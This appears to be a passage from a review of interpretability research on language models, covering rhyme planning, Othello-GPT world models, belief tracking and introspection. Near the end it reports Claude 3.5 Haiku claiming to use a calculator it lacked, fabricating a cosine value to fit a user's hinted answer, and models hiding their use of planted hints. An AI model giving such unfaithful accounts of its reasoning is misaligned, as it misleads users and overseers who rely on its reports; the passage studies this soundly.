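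Maar and colleagues used a different test and reached a more positive conclusion. To change a rhyme from *-ing* to *-ight*, they added this vector at a single token of the first line:

$$s = 1.5\,\left(\bar{h}_{\textit{-ight}} - \bar{h}_{\textit{-ing}}\right).$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activity at that token, in one layer, over 85 first lines with the given rhyme. After a first line ending in *wing*, one Gemma model wrote *Soaring above where true joy will sing* without steering and *Soaring above bathed in a golden light* with steering.

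Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in all 23 models. Nearly all of them produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed. To look for backward planning, the researchers showed each model only its own second line, with the last word removed. The models completed these lines with the original rhyme more often than chance. When the lines had been written under steering, the models completed them with the new rhyme at a similar rate. So the words before the rhyme must have contained some information about which rhyme was coming.

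The smallest models tested by other groups seem to improvise. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave Gemma-2-2B the line about the carrot, and it wrote *A tasty treat, a crunchy habit*. They searched for features that promoted a later word, then suppressed them. They counted a feature as planning only if suppressing it changed the next word, changed at least one word between that and the later word, and removed the later word from the output. No features met these criteria. Features for *habit* mattered only just before the model wrote it, when cues about sound combined with cues about compulsion, such as *had to grab*.

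### What is stored at the line break?

In Haiku, the plan appeared on the line break, a token with no sound or meaning of its own. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for plans at the line break in 14 models from three families. In ordinary text, their probes predicted the token eight places ahead no better than word frequencies did. In couplets, the rhyming word came eight tokens after the line break on average, and probes at the line break predicted it far better. The advantage of these probes over probes at the next position grew with model size and was clear in the largest model of each family.

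They then tested whether the models used this information. They took pairs of first lines that ended in words with similar meanings but different sounds, such as *fright* and *fear*, and patched activity from one line into the other. The table shows how often the completion switched to the rhyme of the line the activity came from when they patched every layer at one position.

| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
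|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

In the ten smaller models not shown, patching the line break never succeeded more than 7 per cent of the time. Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B contained information about the rhyme at the line break, but seem to have taken the rhyme from the last word of the first line instead. Only Gemma 3 27B relied on the line break. When Ma and Rui patched its layers one at a time, patching the last word worked in the early layers, but from around layer 30 patching the line break worked instead. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carried most of the information from the last word to the line break. Patching only the path through those heads changed the rhyme 57 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for replacing all the activity at the line break in the best single layer.

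These percentages are rough because they come from five pairs of prompts, with 20 completions each. But the difference between Gemma 3 27B and the others is too large to be due to chance, and steering with a larger set of lines gave the same pattern. Maar and colleagues had also found that steering at the line break worked well in Gemma 3 27B, and that it worked in Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test.

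Even Gemma 3 27B gets information about the rhyme from more than the line break. When Maar and colleagues blocked attention to only the line break or only the last word, the model still rhymed and planned well, but it did much worse when they blocked both. So patching the line break can redirect the rhyme even though the model can manage without it, much as GPT-2 small could do without its name movers because other heads took over.

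*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) shows how easily the choice of position can affect the conclusion. In one prompt for Gemma 2 2B, the last line was *And found a hidden passage*, and the model only had to supply a final rhyming word. Jacopin suppressed the features for the expected rhyme and injected a feature for *around*. Injecting it at the final position gave *around* a probability of 46 per cent, compared with about 1 in 20 million at any earlier position. The graph has a single sharp peak, like Haiku's, and Jacopin at first presented it as a replication.

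According to a corrected version from July 2026, the peak was in a different place, and the same intervention at the line break has no effect in Gemma 2 2B or Llama 3.2 1B. At the final position the model has only one word left to write, so a change there shows how it chooses the next word, which is not forward planning by Hanna and Ameisen's definition.

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement is about whether a stored rhyme sound is a plan. A model that has processed *fright* has information about how the word sounds, which it needs to find a rhyme. That information describes a word already in the text. It constrains how the next line can end, but a plan would require the model to have selected a particular word for that line, such as *night*.

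Steering the first line's last word from one sound to another is a little like editing that line, so any model that rhymes should then change its rhyme, even if it looks up the sound at the last moment. Maar and colleagues count a representation as forward planning if it encodes some property of the later word, such as its rhyme sound. Hanna and Ameisen also count rhyme features as forward planning, but look for backward planning separately. By a stricter standard that requires a particular word, Haiku's *rabbit* features show a plan, but most of the couplet results don't.

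Ma and Rui's experiment shows that Gemma 3 27B moves rhyme information to the line break and uses it from there, but this doesn't make the information a plan. They measured whether patching changed the rhyme, not whether it produced a particular word or a line that led up to one. The model might still choose the word much later.

The tests for backward planning also differ in ways that could explain their opposite results. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line in view and kept steering the model while it chose the last word. With that much help, a model might find the new rhyme after almost any line, which would hide a modest amount of preparation. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so their models could use only the words of the second line. That test is more sensitive, but it could also detect something other than planning. Many words that rhyme with *night* are about light and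 darkness, and a vector averaged over lines ending in such words may carry their meaning as well as their sound. A model that had started writing about something golden could then choose *light* without having planned to. Using pairs such as *fright* and *fear*, as Ma and Rui did, and then removing the first line would better distinguish planning from the effect of meaning.

Different methods can also miss different things. Hanna and Ameisen selected rhyme features with a rule they expected to miss many of them, and Nainani and colleagues could examine only the features their tools had learned. A negative result from either study is therefore less conclusive than a positive one. Jacopin tried six other methods on Gemma 2 2B, including a steering vector and a patch at the final position, and none produced the intended rhyme. Maar and colleagues did produce intended rhymes with steering vectors,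 but they applied theirs to the last word of the first line.

### The effect of scale

Within each family, larger models generally did better on the tests of planning. Hanna and Ameisen found that forward planning improved before backward planning did. Maar and colleagues found higher scores in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions. But size alone doesn't explain where a model stores the rhyme. Llama 3.1 70B relied on the last word throughout, while the much smaller Gemma 2 9B responded to steering at the line break. Nobody yet knows what in the Gemma models' design or training causes this difference.

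Jacopin suggests that the number of layers matters more than the number of parameters. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, rhyming words appeared in the middle layers and persisted to the output. In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16, they appeared and then faded. The two models also differ in their training data and design, so Jacopin presents this only as a hypothesis.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest why planning might appear late. Backward planning is hard to learn, because a model has to learn separately how to prepare for a noun, a rhyme and so on. It may therefore learn easier ways to reduce its prediction error first. Ordinary training also penalizes a failure to plan only slightly. If the model wrongly predicts *a* before *accountant*, the training text still contains *an*, and the model continues from there. Reinforcement learning, in which a model has to continue from its own output, might favor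 planning more strongly.

If that is right, today's leading models may plan more than the ones in these studies. The open models had at most 70 billion parameters, and Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from 2024. Extrapolating the trend is still risky because it comes mostly from tests of a single word or a single line.

### Code, stories and written reasoning

There is much less evidence for planning outside rhyme and grammatical agreement. In the most direct test, Nainani and colleagues took 60 short Python exercises that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B solved correctly and applied the criteria they had used on the couplet. They classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. The other 36 received neither label, in some cases because suppressing a feature had reduced the output to nonsense.

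In one exercise, the model had to write Python code that sorted a list of pairs by their second element, which has the index 1. It wrote a comma and then a sorting instruction ending in `x[1]`. Features that promoted *1* were already active while it was predicting the comma. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma and never wrote the *1*, so the program sorted by the wrong element. The comma makes sense only if a sorting instruction follows, so this looks like a short backward plan, in which the model chose the comma because it led to the *1*.

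A second example is less convincing. To calculate the tetrahedral numbers (1, 4, 10, 20 and so on), the model used the formula $n(n+1)(n+2)/6$. Suppressing features that promoted *2* made it switch to a different and incorrect method. Nainani and colleagues trace this plan back to the first layer at the word *find* in the instructions. But judging by the format of their prompts, *find* comes before the model has read what to find, so activity at that point can't represent a plan for this particular formula. The features may do a more general job that the program happens to need, and *2* is a common enough token that many features could promote it.

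The researchers also compared this model with the base version, which had not been trained to follow instructions. The base model solved all 11 improvisation exercises but only 7 of the 13 planning ones. On the tetrahedral numbers, it had features for the correct *2* and for a minus sign that belonged to a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus sign led it to the right answer. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction training helps a model choose between plans but doesn't create the ability to plan. Their comparison rests on very few programs and on the assumption that the features were plans.

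For longer texts, researchers have mostly relied on decoding. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) describes a method for reading later tokens from a model's activity while it writes out its reasoning. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, applied the idea to events in stories. Four open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters wrote 500 stories each. Another model divided these into 23,355 events and labelled each by whether it changed a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world. Probes at the end of one event predicted the types of at least the next four events better than guesses based on how often each type occurred overall.

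Much of that information was also in the story so far. When Jung and colleagues trained predictors on the text alone, the probes clearly outperformed them only for the next event. A reader who knows that two characters have just quarrelled can guess that their relationship will change again without planning what happens.

Jung and colleagues also tried to change the stories. They took the direction their probe used to predict changes in relationships and added it to OLMo 3.1 32B's activity at every token. At high strengths, this raised or lowered the share of such events as intended, with some loss of quality. The direction therefore affects what the model writes about, but because they steered from the first word, the result doesn't show that the model had settled on a later event and was writing towards it. In a smaller pilot, the same method didn't give comparable control over Gemma 4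 31B, even though the probes had predicted coming events best in that model.

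## Do models track the state of the situation a text describes?

Suppose a story says that Anna put a key in a box, and later that Ben moved it to a drawer. Knowing where the key is now and where Anna will look for it helps predict what comes next, but the text may never state either directly. Beckmann and Queloz say a model has "state-of-the-world understanding" when it represents facts like these and updates them as things change. A model could also rely on narrower cues, such as which container was mentioned last. It is hard to tell which of these a model is doing with ordinary stories, because nobody can write down everything that is true in them. Much of this research therefore uses a board game, where researchers know the exact state after every move.

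### A board the model never sees

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour. The trapped discs then change colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as F4, with each square represented by an arbitrary token. The training data included no explicit information that the squares formed a grid or that discs change colour. On new games, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for the untrained network. A second copy, trained on a much smaller set of championship games, made an illegal prediction 5.17 per cent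 of the time.

To check whether the model had memorised games, the researchers removed every game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and trained a new copy on the rest. The new copy's error rate was 0.02 per cent on sequences it had never seen. This rules out memorised games, but the model could still have memorised patterns, because different orders of moves can lead to the same board, and a row of three discs near one edge looks the same whatever the opening was.

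Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the board from the model's activity. Linear probes, which detect a fixed direction in that activity, mislabelled at least 20 per cent of squares in every layer, not much better than linear probes did on an untrained network. Probes with an extra nonlinear step cut the error to 1.7 per cent. The researchers concluded that the model represented the board in an essentially nonlinear way.

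*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) gives a simpler explanation. The earlier probes had looked for "black", "white" and "empty", but the model represents each disc relative to the player whose turn it is. A black disc is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next, so no fixed direction can represent "black" throughout a game. When the researchers relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes were 99.6 per cent accurate.

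A probe can find information that a model doesn't use, so both groups also edited the board inside the model. Li and colleagues changed the activity until the probe reported a different disc on one square. They then compared the model's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the edited board, counting both missing and wrongly included moves. The average number of errors was 0.12, compared with 2.68 when they left the activity alone. Nanda and colleagues did about as well just by adding a vector to the stream at each layer,

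$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, p,$$

where $p$ is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at one square and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Changing the owner of a disc this way left 0.10 errors on average, and erasing a disc left 0.02.

Li and colleagues repeated their test with boards that no legal game could produce, and the error was even lower, at 0.06. The training games contained no such boards, so the model can't have learned which moves tend to follow them. Its later layers must be using the earlier layers' representation of the squares.

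Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learned the board's layout. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks on two games at once. One pairing was ordinary Othello and a variant in which trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. Editing the network's representation of the variant's board worked nearly as well with probe directions learned from the ordinary game as with those learned from the variant, so the network had not built two separate boards.

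In another pairing, the two games had the same rules, but one used scrambled names for the squares. The two sets of board directions looked unrelated, but a single rotation brought their similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions. When the researchers applied the same rotation to the network's activity during an ordinary game, the network predicted the right moves for the scrambled game. This is good evidence that the network represents the board itself and not just associations between particular tokens.

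### How the board gets computed

Othello-GPT has to work out most of the board afresh at each position from the list of moves. It can't update the board after each move, as a person following the game would, because each update would have to happen in a later layer than the one before, and the model has only eight layers for up to 60 moves.

In 2024, a group of interpretability researchers concluded that OthelloGPT probably tracks the board using many independent rules, each covering a small part of it. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron that applies one such rule. If someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs", meaning that they belong to the player who has just moved. It doesn't apply the same rule anywhere else on the board. The rule depends on whether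 B4 and C4 are occupied but not on who owns them, so the neuron sometimes fires by mistake. Later layers usually correct the result.

Singh and colleagues automated the search by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board that predicts how active the neuron will be. In layer 5, which helps work out legal moves from the board, trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The model still predicted legal moves well when they replaced those neurons with the corresponding trees.

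Singh and colleagues also tested whether the neurons for each rule matter mainly when that rule applies. A move to a given square can be legal because of a diagonal line of discs or because of a row. They switched off the neurons for one such pattern. On the outer 48 squares, the probability the model gave the move fell below a tenth of its original value in 34 per cent of cases where that pattern made the move legal, and in 8 per cent of cases where a different pattern did. The neurons therefore do roughly what their trees describe, but the model often kept predicting the move without them, so they infer that it has other mechanisms their method misses.

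This resembles the arithmetic circuits, where single neurons follow rules of thumb. It changes the account of how the model obtains and uses the board, but the edits to the board still work. A large set of crude rules can produce a fairly accurate board that other rules then use. The 2024 group couldn't rule out a more compact algorithm running alongside the rules, though it isn't clear that a transformer of this size has the capacity for one.

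The model seems to rely less on its representation of the board late in the game. Nanda and colleagues looked for the earliest layer at which the probes got every square right, and the earliest at which the model's top predictions were exactly the legal moves. From about move 30, the predictions were often correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common as the game went on. The result was similar when the probes had to get only 90 per cent of the squares right, or only the squares that made the moves legal. One explanation is that when few squares are empty and most of them are legal, the model can do well with something simpler than the full board. Yet editing the board representation still changed the model's moves late in the game, with 0.112 errors on average compared with 1.988 without the edit. The researchers suggest that the model uses a simple circuit first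 and then refines the answer with the board.

The simpler route isn't perfect. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that the total probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves rises through the game and reaches 7.1 per cent at move 58. This is compatible with the much lower error rate that Li and colleagues reported, which counts only the most likely move over whole games.

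### Two routes to the same place

Predicting legal moves can be weak evidence that a model tracks the state of a game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game of dropping discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that picks a column at random, without tracking what the columns contain, makes a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time.

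They proposed two stricter tests. If two different sequences lead to the same state, the same continuations can follow both, so the model should treat them alike. If two sequences lead to different states, the model should accept the continuations that are possible only after the first and reject them after the second.

In their main experiment, they trained three transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides between intersections in Manhattan. One was trained on the shortest routes, one on shortest routes with some variation to mimic traffic, and one on random routes. All three almost always proposed a legal turn, and probes could read the current intersection more than 90 per cent of the time. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97 per cent of new trips.

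The table gives their results for these models and for the two versions of Othello-GPT. A perfect model would score 1 on both tests. The last column gives the results when the researchers replaced a tenth of the model's choices with other legal ones.

| Training data | Same state treated alike | Different states told apart (recall) | Valid routes or games after detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
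| Manhattan, varied shortest routes | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Manhattan, random wandering | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.27 | 5% |
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 1.00 | 97% |

The researchers also reconstructed a street map from each model's routes. Even the map from the model trained on random walks had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they added errors to routes from the true map at the same rate as the model made them. The map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one.

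The first test is strict, because a model fails a comparison if even one of 30 sampled continuations contains a step that the model gives less than 1 per cent probability after the other sequence. When the researchers looked only one turn ahead, the random-wandering model scored 1.00 instead of 0.50. Its mistakes appear further along the route, and it still handled detours very well.

The results for the other Manhattan models and for championship Othello are stronger evidence against the idea that models track state. Those models had learned which moves people or route planners usually make, and they failed soon after a game or route departed from those moves. But the random datasets were also far larger, with 20 million random Othello games compared to about 140,000 championship games, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from variety and how much from quantity.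 This matters for language models because the text people write isn't random, but there is an enormous amount of it.

### Using the same structure for a new task

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues tested whether networks trained on Othello could use the board state for a new task, as a person who knows where the discs are can also say which colour is ahead. They gave each possible board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, trained the network a little further on 100 labelled examples, and looked at how it labelled other sequences of moves. A network that relies on the board state should give the same label to two sequences that reach the same board.

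The transformer scored 0.70 on this, about the same as a network with no Othello training (0.71). It was worse than the untrained network at giving different boards different labels (0.62 compared with 0.84). The transformer tended to group together boards that allow the same next moves. When the researchers trained networks to output the whole board, the networks often got some discs wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged.

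Their orbit model, which predicted planets' positions without learning a usable law of gravity, did badly on a similar test. The failure persisted in a simpler version with only two bodies of comparable mass. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the original model was trained on 20 billion tokens of orbits, and looks for the cause of the failure in the assumptions built into the network.

These results are in some tension with the successful edits to Othello-GPT's board, but the two kinds of experiment test different things. The edits show that a trained network uses its board to choose moves, while the later tests show what it can easily learn next. Arbitrary labels for boards are an odd thing to learn, but the tests have some practical relevance, because networks that scored better on them also learned more natural tasks better, such as judging which colour had more discs. The original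 training did not reward a network for keeping details of the board that never affected a legal move.

Kumar and colleagues (2025) extend this worry in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, which compares pairs of small networks that draw the same picture, such as a skull. One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where people evolved pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained the other by gradient descent to copy the finished picture. In the evolved skull network, changing a single weight could open or close the mouth. In the trained copy, changing a weight usually distorted the picture in ways that didn't correspond to any part of a skull. Kumar and colleagues call the trained copy's structure fractured and entangled, and suggest that large models may have this kind of structure too.

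The comparison shows that a network can produce perfect output with disorganised internals. It is weak evidence about language models, because each trained copy learned only one picture, and nothing in its training rewarded representing a mouth as something that could open. A language model's training text describes mouths, keys and boxes in millions of situations, and reusing one representation across them lowers its prediction error. In MetaOthello, networks trained on two games used a shared board representation for both. Researchers have to check in each domain whether the pressure to reuse representations is strong enough.

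### Keys, boxes and beliefs

Vafa and colleagues' 2024 tests also covered language models, using puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But when two sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it often accepted a further clue after one set and rejected it after the other. It scored 0.21 for treating such sets alike, and the best of the eight models, Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters, scored 0.53. These models are now old, and the test measures only their answers, so it can't show what went wrong inside them.

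Circuit studies have mostly looked at smaller pieces of the problem. The first is binding, which means keeping track of which property or place belongs to which thing. If a text first puts a key in box D, then a rose in box C, and ends with *Box D contains the*, a model should answer *key*. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) distinguishes three ways to retrieve it:

- With a positional mechanism, the model works out that box D belongs to the first pair and retrieves the object from the first pair. Earlier studies had found this one. It works well for short lists but becomes unreliable in the middle of longer ones.
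- With a lexical mechanism, the model looks for the object that carries a mark for box D. This can't work here, because *key* comes before *box D* and attention heads can't send information backwards. It could work if the question were which box held the key.
- With a reflexive mechanism, the model stores a pointer to the key itself, which it can follow back to the word *key*. The pointer is useful only if that word is in the text.

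Models combine the three, so one can make up for another's weakness. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, found that the circuit also depends on where the answer is in the list. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The circuits for these two positions shared 41 per cent of their combined connections, compared with 60 to 76 per cent for neighbouring positions. Across all models and all variations on the box task, most circuits transferred in one direction only, which could mean that one mechanism contains another. A circuit found on a mixture of positions could be faithful to all of them without showing these differences.

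Following a changing situation is harder than tracking boxes that never change, because the model also has to apply events in order. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained and fine-tuned language models to give the final order of some objects after a series of rearrangements, much like following cups in a shell game. The models learned one of two methods. In the first, they combine neighbouring rearrangements into one, then repeat this with the results. Eight rearrangements take three rounds this way instead of eight steps, which suits a network with a limited number of layers. In the second, they first track whether the rearrangements amount to an even or odd number of swaps. No order can be reached by both, so this rules out half the possible orders. They then combine rearrangements to choose among the rest.

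Models that learned the first method tended to generalise better. A model's earlier training could affect which method it learned, and the researchers could push it towards either. This is strong evidence that transformers can learn a general procedure for tracking state. It doesn't show that a model uses one when it reads a story, because these models were trained on this particular task.

To follow a story, a model may also have to track what each character believes, which can differ from the facts. Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct short stories in which two characters each fill a container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The researchers then asked the model what one of the characters believed a container held.

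1. The model marks each character, container and drink by its order in the story, for example as the first or second character.
2. At the word *beer*, it brings together the marks for Bob and the bottle.
3. A question about Bob and the bottle produces matching marks, which lead attention heads back to information about the right drink and then to the word itself.

If the story says that Carla could see Bob, the model adds a further mark linking the two characters. It can then use what Bob did to answer a question about Carla's beliefs. If the story doesn't say that Carla could see Bob, the right answer is that she doesn't know. Swapping these marks between stories changed the model's answers as this account predicts.

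So the model keeps more than a single list of facts about the scene, at least in these stories. But the marks depend on order of mention, as does the positional mechanism for boxes, which deteriorates as lists grow. The stories have only two characters and two containers, so they don't test whether the marks also deteriorate with ten. They also don't test characters who learn about an event indirectly, for example through a letter or a lie.

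### When is a set of rules a world model?

Part of the disagreement comes from how "world model" is defined. Chawla and colleagues define it as an internal representation from which one could reconstruct the hidden state of whatever produces the data. Othello-GPT has a world model in this sense. So do the Manhattan models that failed after a few detours, because a probe could read the current location from their activations. A model can therefore meet this definition and still lack much of what people hope for from a world model.

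A good Othello program could be a long list of rules, one for every line of squares on the board, so it doesn't help to ask whether the network contains local rules either. It matters more whether the rules feed into a shared representation of the state that later computations use, or each rule produces its own answer separately.

For the story about the key, a researcher could test this by changing the model's representation of where the key is, then asking where the key is, whether the drawer is empty, and what someone who opens the box will find. The edit should change all the answers consistently if the model uses a shared representation, but only some of them if it uses separate rules. In that case, the answers might contradict each other, with the key in the drawer in one and the drawer empty in another. Othello-GPT can't provide such a test by itself, because it uses its board representation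 only to predict legal moves.

A second test would give the model the same story told in different ways. Ben could move the key before or after several unrelated events, or the text could mention the drawer first. If the model represents the situation, its predictions after each version should agree for many sentences, and patching activity from one version into another should barely change them. The box experiments make this less likely for current methods of binding, since moving an object from first to eighth place in a list changes which circuit retrieves it. But different circuits for reading the text could still produce the answer in a common format. Researchers would have to look for that format in the later layers and check that it persists when the list is long enough for the positional mechanism to fail.

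## Do models have stable beliefs, and can they report how they reach their answers?

A model following a story about a key has to keep track of where the key is only until the story ends. An ordinary belief lasts longer. Someone who believes that Paris is the capital of France relies on that belief in many situations, and can usually tell you that they hold it and sometimes why. People who describe language models in cognitive terms therefore often also assume that a model has a consistent store of beliefs and some access to its own reasoning.

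### Familiar names and invented facts

If a model has a store of beliefs, it should answer differently when the store contains nothing on a subject. Claude 3.5 Haiku has a circuit that makes it do this in some contexts. When Lindsey and colleagues asked it which sport Michael Batkin plays, a name it didn't recognise, it apologised and didn't name a sport. But when they gave it the start of a sentence about Batkin's sport as plain text, outside a conversation, it wrote *Pickleball*.

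In the attribution graph for the apology, features for sports promote the names of sports, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighs them. Features that respond to any conversation between a user and an assistant activate this group, so declining to answer is the default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen it. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for Jordan activate features for known people and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model writes *Basketball*.

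Lindsey and colleagues partly reversed both outcomes. Activating the known-answer features on the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, and suppressing them on the Jordan question sometimes made it produce words such as *Hypothetical*. But activating the unfamiliar-name features didn't make the model decline the Jordan question, and most of the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. They conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

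The circuit can misfire when a name is familiar but the requested fact isn't. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a famous paper he didn't write. Some of the known-answer features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer.

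The wrong answer is probably a guess rather than a stored false belief, since Karpathy works on deep learning and this is one of the best-known papers in the field. The circuit seems to respond to whether the name is familiar, which is only a rough guide to whether the model can answer the question. People make a similar mistake. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites research from the 1990s in which people judged what they would remember by cues such as familiarity, without consulting the memory itself.

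### What a consistent belief would require

In January 2026, Joshua Batson of Anthropic described to *MIT Technology Review* a finding about how Claude handles facts. The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"* reports that Claude uses one mechanism for the fact that bananas are yellow and a separate, unconnected one to confirm that the sentence "Bananas are yellow" is true. Batson compared the model to a book that recommends pizza on one page and pasta on another, where it would make no sense to ask which one the book really prefers.

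A belief can involve different mechanisms for different uses, but those uses should depend on the same information. A person who believes that bananas are yellow might well use different parts of the brain to choose a crayon for a banana and to judge whether the sentence "Bananas are yellow" is true. If they became convinced that bananas are blue, both the choice and the judgment should change. People contradict themselves, so perfect consistency is too strict a standard, but a person who notices a contradiction usually gives up one of the claims.

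If Claude's two mechanisms are unconnected, they fail this test. The model could call bananas yellow and also reject the sentence "Bananas are yellow", and nothing would correct the inconsistency. The most direct check would be to change the colour the first mechanism supplies and see whether the second mechanism's output changes.

The comparison with a book goes too far, though. Editing one page of a book leaves the other pages unchanged, but Gurnee and colleagues could change a Claude model's answers to several different questions by swapping France for China. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" affected only some tasks. Models seem to use shared information for some groups of answers and separate mechanisms for others, so researchers would have to check for consistent beliefs separately for each fact and each way the model uses it.

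### Explaining a sum

Claude 3.5 Haiku's circuit for adding 36 and 59 has no carrying step. Lindsey and colleagues had the model answer in one word and then asked how it got the answer. It wrote that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The graph for the answer *95* in this conversation contained the same features as the graph for the sum on its own, so the model hadn't switched to the method it described.

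Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Training adjusted its weights to produce correct sums, whatever the method. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, where people describe carrying. When the model writes its explanation, its attention heads could in principle read some of the activity left over from the calculation. But it can imitate a human explanation without doing so, and training it to imitate those explanations doesn't reward it for describing its own method accurately.

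### Three written calculations

Models often write out their working before they answer. Lindsey and colleagues traced three cases in which Haiku's written steps related in quite different ways to what the graphs showed.

In the first example, the model had to find the square root of 0.64 as one step of a problem. The graph showed that the model used the square root of 64, as its written working implied. When the researchers varied the answer suggested by the user, the model still got 8 for the square root of 64 and reached the correct final answer, though with some second-guessing.

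In the second case, the model needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out directly. It wrote that it was using a calculator, although it didn't have one, and gave a number. The graph contained no sign of a real calculation, but the method misses parts of the computation, so the researchers can't rule one out. The model might also have favoured digits that are common in cosines, because the cosine of a randomly chosen angle is often close to 1 or −1.

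In the third problem, Haiku had to multiply the same cosine by 5, but the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was about 0.8. In the graph, this number came from the user's 4 and the 5 that the model was about to multiply by. Suppressing the features for either number made 0.8 less likely. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Haiku's written working consistently ended at the new one.

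The true cosine is about 0.755 (for an angle in radians), so 0.8 would look plausible to a reader who didn't check. The step does lead to the final answer, but it gives a false impression of where the value came from. The graph doesn't show why the model used the hint at all, because that seems to depend on what attention heads attend to, which this method doesn't explain.

These three examples are artificial, and the researchers already had a good idea of what they would find. But behavioural tests suggest that the problem is common. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes experiments in which researchers planted hints about the answer in a prompt. The models used the hints but acknowledged them in their written reasoning less than half the time.

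### Reports of injected concepts

A model may also correctly describe itself as a transformer because it learned to in training, without any access to its own architecture. Researchers have to change a model's internal state to find out whether its report depends on that state. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports experiments of this kind, which Anthropic first published in 2025.

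Lindsey set four conditions for introspective awareness. The model's report must be accurate, and it must depend on the state it describes. That dependence must be internal, so a report doesn't count if the model infers its state from its own output. The model must also represent the state as its own. If an experimenter makes the word *love* more likely, a model may write "I am thinking about love" only because *love* was the most likely next word, which would not meet this last condition.

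1. For each of 50 words, such as *bread*, record the model's activity just before it answers a request to talk about that word, and subtract its average activity for other words.
2. Tell the model that researchers may inject "thoughts" into its activity, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
3. On some trials, add the vector for a word to the residual stream while the model reads the question and answers.

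At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the word in about 20 per cent of trials. The released Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. In the successful trials, the model reported an injected thought before it had written anything related to the word, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own text.

When Lindsey injected the vectors during unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no, it didn't answer yes more often, which suggests that the vectors don't simply make "yes" more likely. Opus 4.1 also still detected the injection in 18 per cent of trials when the prompt invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, so it may not be saying yes just because that lets it mention bread. Random vectors worked less well, with 9 detections in 100 trials even at a much higher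 strength.

The ability depends heavily on how the model is asked. In one test, Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment. Injection raised the share of yes answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the injection. Some successful answers also described the injected thought as overly intense or included an emotional reaction, but the experiment gives no evidence that those details were true.

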